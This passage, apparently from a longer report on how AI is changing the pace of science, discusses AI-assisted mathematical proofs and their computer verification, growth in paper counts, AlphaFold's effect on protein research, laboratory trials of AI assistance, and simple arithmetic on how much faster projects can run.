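Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with far more pairs. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) reports that the AI's proof was valid and that people then improved it significantly.

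The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial rules that move every point in a space to another point. The conjecture was that if such a rule stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, another polynomial rule can undo it. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample in three dimensions. Confirming such a counterexample only requires multiplying out the polynomials and finding two points that the rule sends to the same place.

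Yang–Mills theory describes the forces inside atomic nuclei, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically sound. OpenAI's proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". His remark implies high returns to adding researchers, whereas Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have been slow to develop quantum mechanics. Both could be right, because Balaban had left a long, complicated plan with no obvious obstacles that several people could have divided up, while quantum mechanics needed new concepts. Witten thinks the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, the mass gap, is still far off because there is no similar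 plan to follow.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent about six weeks on it with Claude. In a letter quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded together in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He does not yet understand every argument in the proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

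Even when a model gets almost no guidance, its results depend on people who chose the problem, trained the model and checked the answer. OpenAI's October release came from a list of about 4,000 problems, and *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that most of the problems the model solved took a single prompt. The model produced 372 groups of results, so at best it made notable progress on roughly one problem in ten. That success rate would have meant little if mathematicians had not already cared about the questions on the list.

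It is also hard to know how long people would have taken without AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to colleagues months earlier. If the unfinished draft turns out to be correct, Claude brought the result forward by much less than the nine years forecasters had expected a week before.

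### Thinking without experiments

Mathematics is the cleanest test of what extra thinking can achieve, because it does not require telescopes, cell cultures or test chips. When AI does the thinking, the field still needs computing power, but not for experiments. If discovery had not sped up even in mathematics, a speedup in other fields would have been unlikely.

Particle physics allows a comparison between theory and experiment in a field where both groups share conferences, funding and publishing habits. Contaldi (2026) counted their papers on arXiv, leaving out those also listed under computer science. The number of theory papers grew by 4.3 per cent year on year in the first nine months of 2025, and by 21.6 per cent in the same months of 2026. Growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8 to 10.6 per cent. Paper counts do not measure discoveries, but the contrast is what one would expect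 if AI mainly helps with work that can be done at a desk.

The mathematical results also suggest that better thinking can succeed where more thinking of the same quality might not. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem about quantum games and left the stronger form open. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he gave the problem to GPT-5.5 a month before OpenAI's unreleased Astra model proved the stronger form, and that GPT-5.5 made little progress. He tried it only informally, so the comparison is rough.

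Weaker models could have solved other problems if someone had used them properly. GPT-5.5 Pro later reproduced the unit-distance result on its own in eight attempts, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică*. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access arrived at the same central approach. These repeats show that the first discovery was not a fluke, but they added little new mathematics. Running more copies of a model is more useful when they work on different problems.

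The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing water can break down. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, that is 880,000 agent-hours. The average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether a hundred agents would have been enough.

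### Checking proofs by computer

Without a quick way to check proofs, an increase in AI-written mathematics might have been almost useless. Suppose the referees in a field can check 100 proofs a year, and AI starts writing 1,000 a year, half of them wrong. If the referees pick proofs at random, they confirm about 50 theorems a year and leave the other 450 correct proofs unchecked. If computers check the proofs, the field gets all 500 correct ones, and nobody spends time on the wrong ones.

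Lean, a programming language for proofs, makes this possible. An author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has about 17 million lines, and two groups of Lean experts confirmed it one day after he released it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

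Mathematicians have long had programs that check formal proofs. AI can now write those proofs, which used to be the laborious part. *From Trust to Verification* (2026), a Simons Foundation article, describes software engineers who spent spare weekend hours formalising pieces of the prime number theorem. Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones. The Yang–Mills proof fills 1,147 pages in ordinary language and around a million lines in Lean, or about 870 lines per page. OpenAI's models finished the written proof on 9 September and the Lean version on 16 October, according to a company statement quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). Formalising took more than five weeks, so checking is easier than before but still takes time.

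A computer proof checker also can't confirm that the accompanying paper gives the same argument. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof on Navier–Stokes differs from the one in its paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, but mathematicians who study the paper may learn an argument that the computer didn't check.

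*The Day Proofs Became Cheap* (The Random Archivist, 2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had a formal proof. People have to check the rest, and *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) quotes a mathematician who found one of the papers so unintelligible that a journal would have rejected it.

Computer checking has therefore moved the bottleneck from correctness to understanding. The Yang–Mills committee wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the long manuscript. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that an intermediate step in the November paper on matrix multiplication appears to solve a separate problem, open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced this result, which would have been of very little use to other researchers if nobody had noticed it. Fakti.bg's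 *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the Lean proof does not fully cover the result.

### More papers and more knowledge

The number of mathematics papers has grown much faster than people's capacity to read them. METR found that monthly arXiv submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. Contaldi found that the number of papers across all of mathematics rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. The number of distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536, which accounts for about two thirds of the growth. Most of the rest comes from authors writing more papers and working in smaller teams. Single-author papers rose from 29 to 37 per cent of the total.

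In October arXiv began limiting each account to two new papers a month, but submissions didn't visibly fall in the first three weeks. Contaldi expected this, because most of the extra papers come from many people writing one or two each.

Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, used an AI model to read 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026 and record the AI use disclosed in each. The share reporting substantive help from AI, such as constructing a proof, rose from 1.4 per cent in March to 14 per cent in August. The monthly total grew by 1,199 papers between March and July, and papers reporting substantive help accounted for 397 of that increase, or about a third. The true share is probably higher, because some authors don't disclose their use of AI.

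Jin and colleagues also found 717 records of named open problems in the papers with substantive help, and the papers' authors described 510 of them as fully solved. These counts may overstate the amount of new knowledge, because a named problem may be minor and the AI that sorted the records relied on the authors' descriptions without checking the mathematics.

The best attempt to measure the content of papers, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026), uses data from before the surge. It sampled about 70,000 papers up to 2025 and found no rise in theorems per paper. AI reviewers found slightly more errors in proofs from 2025 than in earlier ones, although authors could have used the same tools to catch them. Twice as many papers in 2026 would mean twice as many results if each were as valuable as before, but nobody has yet shown whether this is the case.

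The strongest evidence that knowledge has grown is the solution of specific problems that many good mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Paper counts are weaker evidence because they would give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a routine exercise.

### Why only some fields sped up

Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may simply have spent more on some searches than on others. Anthropic, for example, pledged up to $100 million of free use of its Mythos Preview model to find and fix security flaws. Spending may explain much of the rise in flaws found, but little of the progress in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000, excluding model training. People also spent heavily on agents for the nanoGPT speedrun and got little in return.

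Secrecy is a better explanation for the flat record in algorithms that train and run AI. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped make text generation more than 15 per cent more efficient, and companies have good reasons to hide the details. But the volunteers who develop the chess engine Stockfish have no such reason, and their record is flat too. Secrecy also distorts when discoveries appear to happen. OpenAI held its Yang–Mills proof for more than six weeks and published 372 groups of results in a single day, so a chart of publication dates would show a sudden jump even if the model had found the results steadily.

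Poor data hid an acceleration in the matrix-multiplication exponent, but it can't explain why Stockfish shows none. A third party plays 20,000 games with every development version of Stockfish on the same machine, so its record is one of the best in the comparison.

Results are easier to check in the fields that sped up than in most others. A researcher can confirm a security flaw by running an attack, and a computer can confirm a formal proof. Easy checking lets people discard thousands of failed attempts and gives AI companies a clear signal for training their models. It is not enough on its own, however. Timing a program or playing chess games is also easy, but the fields that test results this way did not speed up.

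Difficulty probably accounts for the rest, but difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. The Riemann hypothesis was settled, while the chess program Stockfish barely changed. In the apple-picking model, agents stop helping once they have found the improvements within their reach. People have tuned Stockfish for years, and all changes to it compete to improve the same program. Mathematics and software have thousands of separate targets, many of which only a few people had ever tried, so agents can work on them at once without duplicating each other. This would make the parallelisation parameter, λ, higher for a broad field than for a single heavily studied problem.

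In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported improving on the best known result in all five optimisation problems they attempted, at trivial cost. METR found it puzzling that such successes had not raised the public records it tracks. This may be because those records cover a few famous programs, where an extra hour of thinking is least likely to find anything new.

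## Biology and other laboratory sciences: data and physical experiments

Mathematicians can check a proof by computer, but biologists, chemists and materials scientists usually have to test their ideas with physical experiments. Cells take time to grow, and instruments cost money. Even so, one of AI's most famous results is in biology, where it learned to predict the outcomes of an expensive kind of experiment.

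### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids. Each chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply work out the order of the amino acids from DNA, but they have traditionally had to find the shape by experiment, for example by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it. This takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, count about 130,000 distinct structures solved and published since the 1970s, less than 0.1 per cent of known proteins.

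A computer can't find a protein's shape by trying every possibility, because even a small protein of 100 amino acids can fold in about 10^47 ways. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that Google DeepMind presented in 2020, learned from examples instead. It compares related proteins from many species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together, they are probably close together in the folded protein, and enough of these clues narrow down the shape. By July 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all known proteins.

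AlphaFold depended on five decades of experiments. Since the 1990s, scientists who want to publish a structure have had to put it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which DeepMind used to train AlphaFold. At $100,000 each, 130,000 structures would cost $13 billion. Even very able AI researchers in 1980 would have had very few structures to learn from.

The problem also had a clear test in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994 in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. Assessors treat a score of 90 out of 100 as being as accurate as an experiment. Winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020. Few laboratory sciences have such a large archive and such a strict test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that AI's clearest breakthroughs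 cluster in fields that already had good data.

### What laboratories did with the predictions

DeepMind's predicted protein structures do not seem to have replaced experiments. Hill and Stein found no fall in the number of structures laboratories solved between July 2021, when DeepMind released its first 365,000 predictions, and early 2024. Leading journals also kept publishing experimental structures at the same rate. Researchers were not just finishing old projects, because over 60 per cent of the most recent structures in the sample came from data collected after the release.

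Biologists have good reasons to keep experimenting. One comparison cited by Hill and Stein found that about 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were significantly out of position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need to know the shape it takes when a drug is attached. But experimenters may also continue because they prefer to do what they are good at.

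AlphaFold's predictions did make one step easier, the interpretation of X-ray data. Researchers usually start this step from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no solved relative than for others. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points, because a prediction could serve as the starting model. Yet the total number of structures hardly changed, probably because the other steps are still slow and often fail. One large American programme published structures for fewer than 3 per cent of the proteins it chose.

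Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold changed which proteins laboratories study. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins that AlphaFold predicts with varying confidence. They estimate that when AlphaFold predicts a protein's whole shape confidently, laboratories publish 41 per cent more structures of it. Follow-up structures of already-solved proteins rose by 64 per cent, but first structures did not increase.

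These increases are hard to reconcile with Hill and Stein's flat total. Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold's average confidence in the proteins that laboratories solve fell by about one point. It should have risen if laboratories had moved from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, so such a move probably doesn't explain the difference. Mohnen and Gans adjust for how much biologists already knew about each protein, which may explain part of the disagreement.

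Evidence on novelty is also mixed. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) tracked 245,396 structures and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2. Mohnen and Gans found that structures of unfamiliar shapes became less common, while structures of known proteins in new positions, or attached to other molecules, became more common. They point out that later AI systems will learn from what laboratories produce now. If laboratories neglect unfamiliar proteins, those systems will have less data where predictions are weakest.

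### Biology papers and new drugs

AlphaFold gave biologists little new information about proteins that already had an experimental structure and much more about the rest, so Hill and Stein compared research on the two groups. Excluding papers that report structures, they found that research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on the others, and by 35 to 40 per cent in 2024. Papers on the unsolved proteins were also about 50 per cent more likely to cite AlphaFold, so something else is unlikely to have caused the rise.

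The comparison has the same weakness as the one used for the émigré chemists. Some biologists may have switched from one group of proteins to the other, so these figures probably overstate the rise in the total number of papers.

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so an early step in drug research is to test which molecules attach to it. Hill and Stein found no relative increase in published tests on proteins with newly predicted structures up to 2024, though the data are noisy and companies keep many of their tests private. The result makes sense, because a structure shows where a drug might attach but not whether the protein causes a disease. To find that out, biologists have to disable the protein in cells or animals and see what happens.

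### More papers on fewer topics

AlphaFold is one tool in one field, but *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) covers AI use across six natural sciences. It analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025, using a language model trained to recognise those that used AI methods, and found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and started leading projects about 1.4 years earlier.

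But AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that similar ones were close together, and found that AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of the map than an equal-sized sample of non-AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Some of the papers citing the same AI paper had nearly identical subjects, which suggests that researchers were unknowingly duplicating each other's work. The availability of data appears to be the main cause of the narrower range, because AI use was concentrated in topics with plenty of data. Popularity and funding made almost no difference.

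The individual gains are compatible with the narrowing. Suppose ten scientists each study a different topic and write one paper a year. Three of the topics have large datasets, and AI triples the output of anyone who works on them. Five of the other seven scientists switch to those topics. Eight people now write 24 papers on three topics, and the remaining two write one each. The field publishes 26 papers instead of 10, but covers five topics instead of ten. Each switch made sense for the scientist who made it. How much more the field discovers depends on whether the eight scientists find different things, which the parallelisation parameter, λ, describes.

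The 4.63 per cent figure compares papers that used AI with other papers. Science as a whole could hardly have narrowed by that much, because fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI. Scientists who write three times as many papers may also cover more ground in total, even if each batch of papers covers less.

Findings about individual papers are more favourable. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) found that research using AI was more novel and received more citations, with the best results where scientists adapted AI to their own field. A paper on a crowded topic can still be novel if it combines ideas in a new way.

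Grants may push in the same direction as data. Northwestern's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports that proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win money from the National Institutes of Health. These proposals also resembled ideas the agency had already funded. If the budget is fixed, every grant won this way means another applicant loses one, much as the Soviet mathematicians competed with Americans for a fixed number of posts.

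### Scientists who use AI are not a random sample

Scientists who use AI differ from those who don't in other ways, so the threefold difference in output doesn't measure the benefit of AI alone. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) found that AI projects received an average of $675,129 from the National Institutes of Health in 2025, compared with $595,135 for other projects. Scientists with more money can hire more people and would probably publish more even without AI.

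Prolific scientists are also more likely to count as AI users just because they write more. In their career data, Hao and colleagues classify scientists by whether they have ever published a paper that used AI. If AI had no effect on output and each paper had a 1 per cent chance of using it, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26 per cent chance of counting as a user, and one with three papers would have a 3 per cent chance. In a group with equal numbers of both, users would have published nearly twice as many papers on average as non-users.

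Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, or only those who published year after year. These checks make it less likely that selection explains the whole advantage, but they don't show that a scientist who doesn't use AI would get a threefold gain from adopting it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

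Evidence on individual projects suggests a much smaller gain. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied proposals to a large international funding agency, including rejected ones, and tracked the resulting publications. In the short run, AI projects did modestly better, with most of the gain among the most successful projects. They differed more in how scientists organised the work, with bigger teams, a larger share of the budget spent on people and a wider range of tasks. Hao and colleagues, by contrast, found 1.33 fewer authors on AI papers. The two results may differ because grant proposals can list specialists who never become authors, but neither study settles the question.

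*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported large gains in discovery after a company gave an AI tool to its materials scientists in random order, but none of its figures are usable. The random order had seemed to solve the selection problem. In May 2025, MIT reviewed the work and announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", as Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025) notes. The paper had appeared in late 2024 and went unchallenged in public for about six months, partly because outsiders can't check the records of an unnamed company's laboratory.

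### A randomised trial at the laboratory bench

A publicly documented trial had a much less exciting result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models.

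In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference well within chance. But more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and they successfully grew cells about six days earlier. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model gave an estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a margin of error from 0.74 to 2.62.

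Novices gain much more from AI on biology questions they can answer at a computer than on laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. At the bench, they also need steady hands and the ability to notice when something looks wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

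The AI models in the trial date from mid-2025 and often gave wrong genetic sequences, a mistake newer models should make less often. The trial also provides little evidence about experienced scientists, who already have the manual skills and might benefit more from advice.

### What scientists use AI for

Scientists mainly use AI for desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. After about a third of their requests, the scientists went back to the AI for clarification, checks or changes, which used up some of the time it saved.

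In a survey for the same study, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would take less time. These expectations are weak evidence that it will, since the software developers in METR's trial believed AI had made them faster although it had slowed them down.

Faster desk work can also leave more ideas waiting to be tested. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science. Many of those ideas may not be worth testing, because AI makes them so easy to produce.

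### How much faster a project can go

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 spent on experiments and 40 on reading, planning, analysis and writing. If AI made all the desk work instantaneous, the project would still take 60 days, so it would run at most 100/60, or 1.67, times as fast. If AI doubled the speed of the desk work, the project would run 1.25 times as fast.

Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose the laboratory spends the 60 days testing molecules one after another until one works. If one molecule in ten works, it needs ten tests on average. If AI picks molecules well enough that one in three works, it needs three, and the experiments take 18 days instead of 60.

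| What AI does | Desk work (days) | Experiments (days) | Total (days) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 | 100 | 1 |
| Doubles the speed of desk work | 20 | 60 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Makes desk work instantaneous | 0 | 60 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Chooses better experiments | 40 | 18 | 58 | 1.72 |
| Makes desk work instantaneous and chooses better experiments | 0 | 18 | 18 | 5.6 |

In this example, choosing better experiments without speeding up desk work helps slightly more than making desk work instant. Better judgement helps more than faster work when experiments are scarce, as it does for AI researchers who share a limited number of large training runs. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, told Buntz (2025), in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, that the constraint is shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones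 to run.

The gain from choosing tests well depends on whether AI can predict the results, which usually requires data from earlier experiments. AI can rank molecules well for a protein that chemists have studied for decades, but may do little better than guessing for one they have ignored. This gives scientists another reason to move towards topics with plenty of data. Choosing well also saves less time when a laboratory can run all ten tests at once, though it still saves money.

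The limit of 1.67 applies to how much faster a single project can finish. If the 60 days are mostly waiting for cells to grow, a scientist whose desk work is done can start other projects in the meantime, as long as there is room in the incubator. Total output could then increase by a factor much larger than 1.67, but each discovery would still take at least 60 days. That minimum matters most where each experiment depends on the result of the last.

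Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) gives a far more optimistic, if rough, estimate of how much AI could speed up science, based on 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the estimated gain is about two times in computational fields with current technology and up to 16 times in the most favourable case, with laboratory work limiting the gain in biology and chemistry. By the arithmetic above, a project can run 16 times as fast only if the steps that AI can't speed up take no more than 6 per cent of the original time. That may be realistic for a project done entirely by computer, but much less so for one that involves growing cells.

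### Automated laboratories and clinical trials

Robots could make experiments faster. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, launched a Cloud Lab in March 2026. Scientists describe an experiment in plain language, and an AI agent quotes a price for running it on the company's robots. Parallel Bio is building a "lights-out" laboratory in which robots handle liquids and collect data around the clock.

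So far, AI has made little difference to laboratory work. In a survey of 300 industry leaders in spring 2026, 54 per cent saw AI delivering value in regulatory documents but only 1 per cent in the wet lab, where people work with cells and chemicals, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. Respondents seem to have been limited to one answer, so the 1 per cent probably understates how many have seen some benefit in the wet lab.

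Automation would help most where staff time limits the pace of experiments. Yudkowsky noted that most laboratories close at night, and a laboratory that runs 24 hours a day instead of eight can do up to three times as many experiments with the same equipment. But automation would not speed up a cell culture that needs two weeks.

Drug development has the longest waits. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes how AI systems such as Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, can do in hours the reading and analysis that would take a research team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. But a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to reach patients, so saving six months of desk work shortens the process by only about 5 per cent. Patients in a trial have to take the drug for long enough to show whether it works and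 whether it harms them.

Some of the delay comes from rules and organisation. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that many parts of drug development depend more on policy and operations than on better science. Saquinavir, the first HIV drug of its kind, reached patients in 1995, six years after researchers published the structure of the protein it blocks. This usually takes 10 to 15 years, but regulators had created faster reviews in response to the AIDS epidemic, which shortened the process without AI.
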